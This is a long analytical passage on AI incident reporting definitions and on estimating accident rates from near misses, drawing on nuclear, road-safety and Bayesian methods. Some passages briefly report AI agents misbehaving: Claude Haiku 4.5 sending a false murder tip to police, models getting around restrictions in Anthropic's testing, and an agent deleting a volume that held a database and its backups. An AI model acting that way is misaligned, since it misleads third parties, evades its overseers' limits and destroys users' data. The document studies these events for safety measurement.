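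Fortune and The Business Times reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Whether the tip counts depends on the definition:

| Definition | Would the false tip count? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably, as near harm |
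| OECD | As a hazard, not an incident |
| CSET's later framework | Probably as an issue, not a near miss |
| MIT's scale | Level 1 at most |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No, it caused none of the listed harms |
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | No |
| Gomez and colleagues' flowchart | Probably as an alert |

The AI Incident Database normally leaves out model errors that stay inside testing, but this one reached a real police force. Near harm also requires an event outside the AI system, and marking the tip as spam was such an event. An editor could still reject the incident by arguing that a tip nobody acted on was never close to hurting anyone.

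CSET defines a near miss slightly differently, as an event in which only randomness, luck or an atypical intervention prevented the harm. A public tip line presumably gets false tips all the time, so discarding one is routine, and the event looks more like an issue than a near miss. If detectives had been about to question an innocent person when Anthropic called, the event would be classified the same way under both definitions.

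Nobody was hurt, so the only SB 53 trigger that the tip comes close to meeting is the one for deception. That trigger covers deception of the developer, but the tip misled the police. The other actions in Anthropic's report come closer to meeting it, because the models were getting around restrictions. The law exempts behaviour in an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it. But working around a restriction is not necessarily deceptive, and it would be hard to argue that actions with minimal impact showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

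So neither the AI Act's definition nor California's would have required a report, and the two-month delay would not have missed a deadline under either law. Gomez and colleagues' flowchart would probably have produced an alert, because other companies' agents may also have live internet access during tests. The alert would have helped those companies even though the tip did no damage.

### How much companies should have to report

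The strongest practical argument for narrow reporting duties is workload. Suppose 1,000 companies each record the same events in a year as the example log, and an official needs an hour to read a report. If companies report all 450 harmful attempts, the agency receives 450,000 reports and needs about 250 full-time readers, each working 1,800 hours a year. If they report only the one action that nobody undid, the agency receives 1,000 reports, which a single part-time official can read. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same trade-off inside companies, where people have to check the alerts that automated monitors raise.

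Vague reporting triggers make the load worse. "Could plausibly lead to harm" has no obvious limit. In the earlier example, two raters each picked ten actions that they thought could have cost over $1 million, and only four actions were on both lists. A company that faces fines for not reporting will send in everything, while one that fears bad publicity will send in very little, and both can defend their reading of the trigger.

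The case for including near misses is that the duty to report otherwise begins too late, as it does with stolen model weights. Several uses of incident data that Wei and Heim list also require near misses. For example, an agency can't judge how well safeguards work if it has records only of their failures. Sidhu and colleagues note that older high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Specialists still disagree about whether to include them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) says it is contested whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive, and adds that effective incentives for disclosure are hard to design.

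Two tiers of reporting would meet most of the objections. McGregor and colleagues write that US aviation operators must always report accidents but can choose whether to report lesser incidents, unless an authority demands a report. They suggest a similar lower tier for AI, in which a company could disclose an event without conceding that it was an incident, perhaps in exchange for a waiver of penalties.

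The lower tier doesn't need a narrative for every event. In the example log, a duty to report each action that cost at least $100,000 before recovery would produce ten full reports, covering the nine half-reversed actions and the one that nobody undid. The other 440 actions could go into a single table showing how many were blocked, how many were reversed, and the total number of tasks, which was one million. A thousand such companies would file 10,000 reports, which about six people could read, and 1,000 short tables.

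Some events, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, should require a full report whatever they cost. Because the $100,000 threshold applies to losses before any recovery, a company would not have to predict on the second day whether it will get the money back.

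## Turning near misses into an estimate of the accident rate

A company that files the short table described above, with its blocked actions, reversed actions and total tasks, has enough data for a base rate. In calculating it, an analyst can count near misses as a separate class or use them to estimate how often the rarer, harmful events should occur. For the second method, the analyst needs a model of what else would have had to fail for a near miss to cause harm, and can easily count the same harm twice.

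### Four rates from one log

The example log covers one million tasks and gives four different rates:

| Event class | Events per million tasks | Range of underlying rates that fit the count |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 450 | 409 to 494 |
| Harmful actions that took effect | 50 | 37 to 66 |
| Lasting harm | 10 | 5 to 18 |
| Total loss | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |

"Lasting harm" means that staff could not restore everything, so it excludes the 40 fully reversed actions. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, which assumes the events are independent. A single total loss is consistent with a rate anywhere from one in 40 million tasks to one in about 180,000, so the company knows very little about how often its worst outcome happens.

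Each class contains the ones below it. Someone who adds up the column gets 511 "incidents" and counts the total loss four times.

A rate also depends on which tasks are counted as exposure. Suppose all 450 attempts came from 100,000 tasks in which the agent had permission to delete files or make payments. If the company gives that permission in 200,000 tasks next year and the agent behaves as before, there will be about 900 attempts. The rate per task doubles, but the rate per task with permission stays at 4.5 per thousand. The rate per task is the right one for estimating the company's total risk, while the rate per task with permission is better for judging whether the agent has become less reliable.

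Analysts need to group events with a common cause before calculating a range. If one flaw caused all 40 fully reversed actions, as in the bank threshold example, the 50 actions have only 11 causes. The rate for the past year is still 50 per million, because all 50 actions took effect, but the range of 37 to 66 is far too narrow. Next year's figure could be about 10 if engineers fix the flaw, or 90 if another flaw like it appears. Reporting both counts, 50 actions and 11 causes, is safest.

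### Why public databases cannot supply a rate

Public databases of AI incidents don't record how many tasks went well, and they capture only a small and changing share of those that went badly. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six filters between an event and its entry:

1. The harm occurs and someone can detect it.
2. Someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
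3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition.

Losses multiply across the filters, so if each of the six lets through half of what reaches it, one event in 64 gets an entry. If each lets through 56% instead, the number of entries nearly doubles, although no single filter has changed much. Near misses are the least likely to get an entry, since they leave no victim to complain. Of the 450 attempts in the example log, the press would probably hear only of the total loss, and might not hear of that either.

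The number of entries is the product of three things: exposure, harm per unit of exposure, and the share of harms that get an entry. In this invented example, a doubling of any one of them has the same effect:

| | Tasks | Harms per million tasks | Share that get an entry | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 million | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| Year 2, if reporting doubles | 100 million | 10 | 4% | 40 |
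| Year 2, if use doubles | 200 million | 10 | 2% | 40 |
| Year 2, if the system becomes twice as harmful | 100 million | 20 | 2% | 40 |

Anyone who sees only the last column can't tell these cases apart. Reporting can also shift for minor reasons. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%, so the count could change noticeably if a few of them lost interest. The OECD's monitor groups news articles in a rolling four-day window, so a case that returns to the news months later, for example when a lawsuit begins, can appear as a new event.

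Mengesha and colleagues show how far counts and rates can diverge. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
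| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.6 times |

The entries suggest a nearly tenfold rise in harm, but the estimates show total harm rising by about 70% and harm per conversation falling. Those estimates are rough because they apply figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, they assigned a 59% probability to rising use with falling harm per conversation, 10% to a rise in both, and 32% to "unclassifiable".

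They also argue that comparing two periods is more robust than using either count alone, because a stable bias cancels out. That is true if the share of harms reported stays the same, which is doubtful for a subject that attracts more press attention every year. The method also misses a harm that rises and is reversed within one period, because it compares only whole periods.

### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

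Nuclear power has much better data. By law, US plants must report every failure or weakening of a safety function to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has inspectors permanently on site. Sattison (2004) calls compliance "virtually absolute" in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*. The exposure, in reactor-years, is also known. Since 1979 the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program has used these reports to estimate how close each event came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt.

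The main tool is an *event tree*. It starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Every path through the tree ends in safety or in core damage, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. Suppose a plant loses its main feedwater, the supply that carries heat away from the reactor. In this simplified tree with invented numbers, core damage requires two further failures:

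| Safeguard | Chance of failure after an ordinary loss of feedwater | Chance of failure if the emergency pumps did not start |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pumps | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Another way of cooling the reactor | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Both | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |

The 1 in 10 is the chance that staff could not have got the pumps working in time. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* describes the rule behind this figure, in which an analyst assigns a failure that happened the probability of not recovering from it and gives every other failure its ordinary probability. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

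A real event of this kind happened at the Farley plant in Alabama in March 1978. One emergency pump failed to start, and open valves diverted the water from the other two until someone closed a valve by hand. The NRC scored the event at 1 in 100.

When equipment is broken but nothing happens that would require it, the analyst calculates how much the probability of core damage increased while it was out of order. Suppose an emergency generator is broken for 96 days, or 0.26 years. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year and that the remaining safeguards then fail once in 1,000 times. The probability of core damage during those 96 days is 0.26 × 0.03 × 0.001, or about 8 in a million. It would have been much smaller with a working generator, so nearly all of it is due to the breakdown.

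NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets these thresholds:

| Class | Probability of core damage, or increase in it |
|---|---|
| Precursor | at least 1 in a million |
| Important precursor | at least 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | at least 1 in 1,000 |

When something has triggered the sequence, such as a reactor shutdown, meeting the lowest threshold isn't enough for the event to count as a precursor. It must also score at least as high as a lasting loss of feedwater, or of the main way of removing heat, would score at that plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana led to an automatic shutdown. The event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it wasn't a precursor. A loss of grid power at South Texas Unit 1 that July scored 4 in a million and was one. An analyst who needs to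 rank events should use the scores, because the count can include a less dangerous event and leave out a more dangerous one.

Failures that overlap in time need a separate analysis. In one of the NRC's examples, two different safety pumps are each out of order for three months, and the periods overlap by a month and a half. The analyst scores the overlap with both pumps out of order and the rest of the time with only one out. If the second pump was out for planned maintenance, the plant's model already allows for that possibility, so the analyst must not count it twice.

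The last significant precursor on the NRC's list was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In February 2002, the plant reported leaks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. The vessel's head was also damaged. Other faults, found on different dates, meant that debris could have clogged a screen in the emergency cooling system and that pumps needed after a leak might have failed. The NRC assessed all these problems together and estimated that they increased the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. No core damage occurred, so a count of accidents would not include Davis-Besse.

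### What the yearly counts show

The NRC received 165 reports in 2024, and the first screening removed 141, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysis of the other 24 found nine precursors, and an inspection found a tenth that the plant had not reported. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) continues the series.

Two of the ten precursors in 2024 came from the same generator failure at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. The generator served both of the plant's reactors, so the NRC counted the failure once for each. This is consistent with measuring exposure in reactor-years, since both reactors were at risk. The failure should count only once in an estimate of how often generators break.

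The NRC found 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors therefore gives little idea of the total risk, because adding or removing one large event can change the total more than a decade of small ones does.

Comparisons over time are difficult even with data this good. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) counts 138 precursors for 2009 to 2018, almost twice as many as in the ten years to 2024. But plants also submitted fewer reports, 165 in 2024 compared with 300 to 400 a year around 2018. Either safer plants or a change in what plants consider reportable would explain both declines.

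An earlier drop, from 63 precursors in 1987 to 32 in 1988, came almost entirely from a change in the counting rule. In 1988 the program counted only precursors above one in a million, and 33 of the 1987 precursors met that standard. Sattison concludes that the selection rules and models changed too much for the program's reports to show overall risk trends.

### The first estimate and later experience

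Minarick and Kukielka published the program's first study in 1982. They examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, selected 169 precursors and estimated that severe core damage would occur 2.3 times per 1,000 reactor-years, or about once every four years across 100 reactors. The next study, covering 1980 and 1981, used the same method and estimated 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, 14 times lower, even though the number of precursors had risen from about 15 a year to 29. The later events were individually less dangerous, which Sattison attributes partly to more reliable systems and added safeguards.

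The industry's own estimates are lower still. They are based on detailed models of each plant's equipment rather than on precursors. For US plants, the estimated frequency of core damage is less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and perhaps as low as once in 100,000 at the best-protected plants, according to Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*.

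US reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1980 without core damage, which is enough to test the highest of these figures but not the others:

| Rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 4,000 reactor-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 in 1,000 (first study) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1.6 in 10,000 (second study) | 0.64 | 53% |
| 1 in 100,000 (low end of the plants' models) | 0.04 | 96% |

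The first study's rate did not continue after 1980, but it could still have been right for the 1970s, because the NRC required many changes after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's fuel melted. Wheatley and colleagues also estimate a high rate before that accident and a roughly hundredfold drop afterwards, but this isn't independent confirmation because their estimate also relies on US precursor data.

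The worldwide record fits the lowest figure less well. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. A rate of 1 per 100,000 reactor-years would predict 0.15 accidents, while the observed rate is 3.3 per 10,000. The observed rate also depends on grouping, because one tsunami struck all three Fukushima reactors. Counting those three as one accident lowers the rate to 2 per 10,000.

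### The method on the example log

Applying precursor analysis to the AI agents requires two probabilities. Of the 450 harmful attempts, 50 got past the safeguard, so the chance of getting past it was 1/9. Of those 50 actions, 10 did lasting harm, so the chance of lasting harm once past the safeguard was 1/5. Each of the 400 blocked attempts therefore had a 1/9 × 1/5 = 1/45 chance of ending in lasting harm, which gives 400/45 ≈ 8.9 expected cases in total.

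Adding the 8.9 cases estimated from the stopped attempts to the 10 observed cases would overstate the rate, giving 18.9 per million tasks instead of 10. If the year repeated itself with another 450 attempts, we would expect one in nine, or 50, to get through, and one in five of those, or 10, to do lasting harm. The 8.9 is a second estimate of mostly the same harm, based on the attempts that the safeguard happened to stop.

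The mistake gets worse if an analyst scores each event by how far it got, as the nuclear program does:

| Outcome | Events | Expected cases if every attempt scores 1/45 | Score by how far the event got | Expected cases by that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 400 | 8.9 | 1/45 | 8.9 |
| Took effect, fully undone | 40 | 0.9 | 1/5 | 8.0 |
| Lasting harm | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 10.0 |
| Total | 450 | 10.0 | | 26.9 |

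Scoring each attempt before its outcome is known gives the right total. Scoring each event by how far it got gives nearly three times as much, because it counts the same risk once at each stage. With *n* attempts, a chance *p* of passing the block and a chance *q* of lasting harm after that, the true expected number of lasting harms is *npq*, while the inflated sum is *npq*(3 − *p* − *q*). The sum approaches three times the true figure as the two safeguards become more reliable, and each additional safeguard adds roughly the true figure once more.

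The individual scores are still useful, because an action that took effect was closer to lasting harm than one the safeguard blocked and deserves more of an investigator's time. The only error is adding up the scores and calling the total a rate.

### Criticism of the sum, and the repairs

The NRC's program has the same difficulty. The usual estimate divides the sum of the scores by the exposure:

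Estimated accident rate = (sum of conditional core damage probabilities) / (reactor-years)

*The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) shows that the sum overestimates the rate of severe core damage. Wheatley and colleagues attribute part of the excess to the NRC's scoring Three Mile Island as 1. A relief valve stuck open in that accident, but it might have closed. If a near miss counts for less than 1 based on further failures that could have happened, an accident should also count for less than 1 because some of its failures might not have happened.

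The NRC's current list of significant precursors omits Three Mile Island because the core was actually damaged. The scores of the listed precursors from 1973 to 1979 add up to about 0.96, so the expected number of accidents for those years is roughly one, and one occurred. Adding Three Mile Island to the sum would give 1.96, which roughly doubles the estimate, as does adding the 10 observed cases to the 8.9 expected ones in the example log.

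The sum also depends heavily on two events, which make up 0.7 of the 0.96. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems, scored 0.4. A 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California scored 0.3. An analyst who scored each at 0.1 instead would cut the total by about half.

Johnson and Rasmuson's solution is a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior estimate and updates it with the evidence. It estimates how often a safeguard fails from the safeguard's successes as well as its failures. In the example log, the 450 attempts are likewise 450 tests of the block, and the 50 actions that took effect are 50 tests of the recovery. Multiplying the number of attempts by the two failure rates gives about 10 that get past both safeguards. This counts each event once at each safeguard it reached.

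They also propose assessing a past period by the probability that it would contain at least one accident. In the example log, the expected number of total losses is 1, so the probability of at least one is about 63%. Even if the risk stayed the same, more than a third of years would pass without a total loss, and a manager could easily mistake one of those years for an improvement.

*Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the plain sum with three alternatives, proposed by Cooke and Goossens, by Bier, and by Abramson, using precursors from 1990 to 1993. An analyst who publishes a rate based on precursors should therefore name the formula as well as the data.

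### When the calculation adds information

On the example log, the corrected calculation gives 10 cases of lasting harm, the same as the number observed, because both probabilities came from the same 450 attempts. Precursor analysis adds information only when the probabilities come from another source, such as an earlier year, a test of the safeguard or another company's records.

Suppose the company releases a new version of its agent. In the first 10,000 tasks, the agent makes nine harmful attempts and the safeguard blocks them all, so the observed rate of harm is zero. Using last year's probabilities, nine attempts give 9/45 = 0.2 expected cases of lasting harm, or 20 per million tasks, which is twice last year's rate. This evidence is thin, since the old version would make nine or more attempts in 10,000 tasks about 4% of the time, but it gives the company a reason to look more closely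 before anyone is hurt.

The estimate assumes that blocked actions resemble those that got through, which may not be true. If the safeguard catches large deletions more reliably than small wrong payments, the blocked actions would have been harder to undo. With a 1/2 chance of lasting harm instead of 1/5, the 400 blocked attempts would give 22 expected cases rather than 8.9. The company can't tell from the log, because nobody had to undo an action that never took effect. It could find out by running a sample of the blocked actions on a copy of the data and trying to restore it.

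An event tree can also omit a path. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models omitted 30% of the non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Missing paths make the estimate too low and double counting makes it too high, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. Nuclear engineers had been building such models for decades by then, so a company drawing its first event tree for an AI agent will probably miss more.

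### Estimating crashes from how close vehicles came

Road safety researchers use a method that doesn't require a list of safeguards. They measure how close vehicles came to colliding, usually as *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A value of zero is a crash. Cameras at a junction can record many close encounters in a few days, even though a year may pass there without a crash.

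The researchers then fit an extreme-value distribution, a curve for the rarest values in a set of data, and extend it to zero. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with the first such model for crashes and describes two ways of choosing the data. One takes the closest encounter in each block of time, such as each hour. The other takes every encounter closer than some threshold. The final step scales up the result, as in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026):

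Crashes per year = crash risk in the observed period × (hours in a year / hours observed)

In an invented example, cameras record a junction for 40 hours and find 200 encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds. The times average 0.15 seconds below that threshold. With the simplest curve, an exponential one, the chance that such an encounter reaches zero, meaning a crash, is e^(−1.5/0.15), or about 1 in 22,000. That gives about 0.009 crashes in 40 hours, or about 2 a year if the 40 hours are typical of day and night.

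Small errors in the average have a large effect:

| Average distance below the threshold | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|
| 0.13 seconds | 0.4 |
| 0.15 seconds | 2.0 |
| 0.17 seconds | 6.4 |

With only 200 encounters, chance alone could produce any of these averages. The choice of threshold adds uncertainty. Liu (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, warns that researchers often choose it subjectively, which can bias the result. Liu proposes estimating the threshold from the data together with the rest of the curve, and compares five versions of this model in a test at three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia.

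Extrapolating from near misses to crashes can produce estimates that are far too high. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) compared predictions with the 36 crashes observed at nine sites from 2016 to 2020. A model with a modified formula for crash risk came closest to the observed number. Another formula predicted 388,392 crashes. If that figure covers the same sites and years, it amounts to about one crash per hour at each site.

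Nobody would believe such a figure for a road junction, because the police have records of crashes there. For a type of accident that has never happened, an error of that size could go unnoticed. If researchers choose a model because it best fits the known crashes, that fit is weak evidence that it will predict future ones. They could test the model better by settling on it first and then comparing its predictions with crashes at new sites.

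The example log records only that a safeguard blocked an action, not how close the action came to causing harm. An operator could record closeness, for example as the number of hours left to undo a deletion when staff noticed it. If staff notice most deletions with 40 hours left and a few with only two, the curve would give an estimate of how often they will be too late. But that estimate would cover only losses caused by running out of time. The agent at PocketOS deleted the data through a route that had no undo period, so a record of hours left would not have helped predict that loss.

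## What a successful recovery says about the safeguard

Suppose an agent deletes data, and staff notice with two hours left and restore it. This is a reason to expect more failures, but also to expect that staff will catch the next one. Whether it should raise or lower an estimate of the accident rate depends on whether the analyst knew less beforehand about how often the agent fails or about how often staff catch and reverse its failures.

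The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) illustrates the two readings with a tank that repeatedly comes close to exploding. Safety professionals know roughly how many near explosions occur for each real one, so they take each additional near explosion as a sign of more risk. Workers who don't know that ratio see that the tank has nearly exploded hundreds of times without ever exploding, and they conclude that the protection must be good. Sandman considers both inferences rational, given what each group knows.

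### When a near miss raises the estimate

There are two unknowns: λ, the number of failures per year, and *p*, the chance that the safeguard misses a failure. An accident is a failure that the safeguard misses, so the accident rate is λ × *p*. The usual Bayesian priors for both work like a record of past events:

- A gamma prior (*a*, *b*) for λ is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *b* years. Its average is *a*/*b*.
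- A beta prior (α, β) for *p* is roughly equivalent to having already seen the safeguard miss α failures and catch β. Its average is α/(α + β).

Now suppose the system runs for another *T* years and fails *n* times, and the safeguard catches every failure. The analyst adds *n* failures and *T* years to the first record, and *n* catches to the second. If the two unknowns are independent, the averages multiply:

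Expected accident rate = (*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *T*) × α/(α + β + *n*)

The number of near misses, *n*, appears once above a line and once below. The part of the formula that changes with it is

(*a* + *n*)/(α + β + *n*) = 1 − (α + β − *a*)/(α + β + *n*)

If α + β is greater than *a*, the fraction on the right shrinks as *n* grows, so more near misses in the same period raise the estimate. If α + β is smaller than *a*, more near misses lower it. If the two are equal, the number of near misses doesn't affect the estimate.

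In words, each near miss adds one event to both records, and one event changes a short record more than a long one. Two examples, each covering one further year, show the effect:

| | New agent, familiar safeguard | Familiar agent, new safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for failures (*a*, *b*) | 1, 10 | 20, 200 |
| Prior for the safeguard (α, β) | 1, 9 | 1, 1 |
| Expected accidents per year after a year without failures | 0.0091 | 0.050 |
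| Expected accidents per year after one caught failure | 0.0165 | 0.035 |

In the first case, the company knows little about the agent but has the equivalent of ten tests of the safeguard. One caught failure doubles the agent's estimated failure rate, from 1/11 to 2/11, but lowers the safeguard's estimated chance of missing a failure only from 1/10 to 1/11, so the estimated risk of harm rises. In the second case, the agent has a long record and the safeguard has almost none. The estimated failure rate rises by only 5%, while the estimated chance of a miss falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the estimated risk of harm falls.

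This goes a little further than Sandman's account. A near miss isn't a warning if the analyst knows the safeguard fairly well but knows the failure rate even better. With 20 past failures on record, a near miss would still be reassuring after ten tests of the safeguard.

The comparison also holds only if the period stays fixed. If the new agent in the first case fails once every year and the safeguard catches every failure, the estimate rises from 0.01 to about 0.028 after eight years. It then falls as the successes build up, and returns to 0.01 after 80 years.

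The example log falls on the borderline. It has 450 harmful attempts in one million tasks, so *a* is 450. If we treat the block and the recovery as one safeguard, it failed in the 10 attempts that did lasting harm and worked in the other 440, so α + β is also 450. Suppose the agent carries out another 500,000 tasks without doing lasting harm. The estimate is then 10/1.5, or about 6.7 cases per million tasks, whether the agent made five harmful attempts in those tasks or 500. Precursor analysis had the same limit on this log.

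The company can change this by testing. If it runs 1,000 harmful actions on a copy of the data, α + β rises to 1,450, and further near misses in live use then raise the estimate. According to Sattison, the US nuclear program also counted both tests and real demands when it estimated how often safeguards failed. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2023) proposes a more elaborate Bayesian method, which also uses generic data, for industrial accidents too rare to supply their own statistics.

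### Luck and shared weaknesses

The formula counts every recovery as a success for the safeguard, which is wrong if something else caused the recovery. Suppose that in the second case the new safeguard missed the failure, and a customer noticed it by chance in time. The event then counts as a miss, and the expected rate of failures that get past the safeguard is 21/201 × 2/3, or 0.070 a year. That is twice the rate if the safeguard had caught the failure.

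It can be hard to decide what counts as luck. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two years later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Pentagon officials that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion, according to Dan Drollette, executive editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. McNamara called this chance. But if engineers had designed those wires to stay apart in a crash, the design would be a safeguard that held, and the event would be some evidence that it would hold again.

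Luck can also be regular enough to count as a weak safeguard. If an agent's mistakes at night do no harm because the clients' offices are closed, that protection will last until the company signs a client in another time zone.

The other assumption is that the failure rate and the safeguard are independent. In practice a careless company probably has more failures and worse safeguards. In an invented example, half of companies have 0.1 failures a year and half have 0.4. Half have safeguards that miss 10% of failures and half have safeguards that miss 70%. An analyst looks at one company after a single year:

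| Expected accidents per year | After a year without failures | After one caught failure |
|---|---|---|
| The two problems are unrelated | 0.091 | 0.081 |
| The same companies have both problems | 0.125 | 0.144 |

The near miss is reassuring in the top row but a warning in the bottom row, where the failure suggests that the company is one of the careless ones, whose safeguards are also bad. An analyst who multiplies the two averages without checking whether they are related can get both the direction and the size wrong.

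Counting repeated failures with one cause as independent tests can make the estimate too low. If 40 caught failures in the second case are independent, the estimate falls to 0.007. If one flaw produced all 40 and the safeguard handled them all in the same way, they are closer to a single test, and the estimate is 0.035, five times higher.

Successes against one kind of failure may also not show whether a safeguard works against another. At PocketOS, the deleted volume held both the database and its backups. Staff could have restored single files from those backups a hundred times without learning what would happen if the agent deleted the whole volume.

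### The rule of three

A safeguard that has never failed can still fail next time. After *n* successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failure is about 3/*n*. If the chance of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5%, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Successes in a row | Upper bound by the rule | Exact upper bound |
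|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33% | 28% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The new version of the agent in the previous section made nine harmful attempts, and the safeguard blocked them all. By the exact figure, the safeguard's chance of missing an attempt could be as high as 28%. Last year's safeguard missed one attempt in nine and would have blocked nine in a row about 35% of the time, so the company has no good evidence of an improvement. The company would need to see 26 blocked in a row to rule out the old rate at this level of confidence.

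The bound is deliberately cautious, so it shouldn't be used as a best guess. With the prior α = β = 1, the average estimate after nine successes is 1/11, or 9%, which is about a third of the bound. The average is the right figure for a budget, but the bound is better for deciding whether to remove a second safeguard because the first seems reliable.

The same rule works for distance or time. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was at least that safe. According to Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a 2016 paper on this problem, *Driving to Safety*, argues that judging driverless cars will require measures other than side-by-side comparisons with human drivers. Near misses are an obvious candidate, but an analyst can use them only with some independent knowledge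 of how often they turn into crashes.

### How people judge a lucky escape

Few people do this arithmetic when they hear about a near miss, and experiments suggest that they give the good outcome too much weight. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one.

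In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures, but only some also read a paragraph about a near miss. Those who read it felt safer and were more willing to take the risk. The chance of failure was the same for both groups, so this was clearly a mistake for anyone who believed the data. It is less clearly a mistake for someone who doubted the data, because the near miss is then some evidence that the danger is smaller than stated.

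The same researchers later found the effect in decisions about flood insurance and hurricane evacuation, even among people with a particular interest in natural disasters. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Sandman describes the research as separating "resilient" near misses, in which people seem to have prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, in which only luck did. Resilient near misses made people take substantially fewer precautions, while after vulnerable ones people took about as many as those who had heard of no near miss.

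A single event can fit either description. Someone reporting on a restored database could truthfully write "the backup worked and we lost nothing" or "the only surviving copy was the one the agent's token happened not to reach". On this evidence, a manager who reads only the first will probably spend less on backups than one who never heard of the incident.

Dillon and Tinsley repeated the hurricane experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015). People who had heard about an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard about one with obvious damage or had no near-miss information. The harmless near miss seemed to have this effect by making people more optimistic in general, without changing their appetite for risk.

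Most of this evidence comes from one small group of researchers and from hypothetical scenarios. A study with a different design found the opposite effect. Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, combined seven experiments in which 841 students chose a house in a simulated world 400 times, earning points each time unless a disaster struck. One village was safe. In a second, disasters were rare but hit about 90% of the houses, and in a third they were ten times as common but hit about 9%. The risk to any one house was therefore the same in both dangerous villages. A near miss was a disaster that hit neighbouring houses but not the participant's own. The table shows how much the share of participants who moved house rose or fell immediately afterwards:

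| Event | Rare, large disasters | Common, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Own house hit | +53 percentage points | +45 |
| Near miss | +14 | +8 |
| Disaster in another village | −1 | −4 |

Near misses made these participants slightly more cautious, though far less than a direct hit did. But moving house is an imperfect measure of caution, because some people moved within the same village, where the risk was no lower. The risks were also shown on the screen throughout, so neither a near miss nor a direct hit gave anyone a reason to change their estimate.

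The two sets of results may be compatible. Liang and colleagues' participants saw burnt-out squares all around their own house, which resembles the near misses with obvious damage in the hurricane experiment. In Dillon and Tinsley's studies, people relaxed after near misses that left no visible damage. Most near misses in software leave no visible damage either. A blocked payment, for example, leaves only a line in a log.

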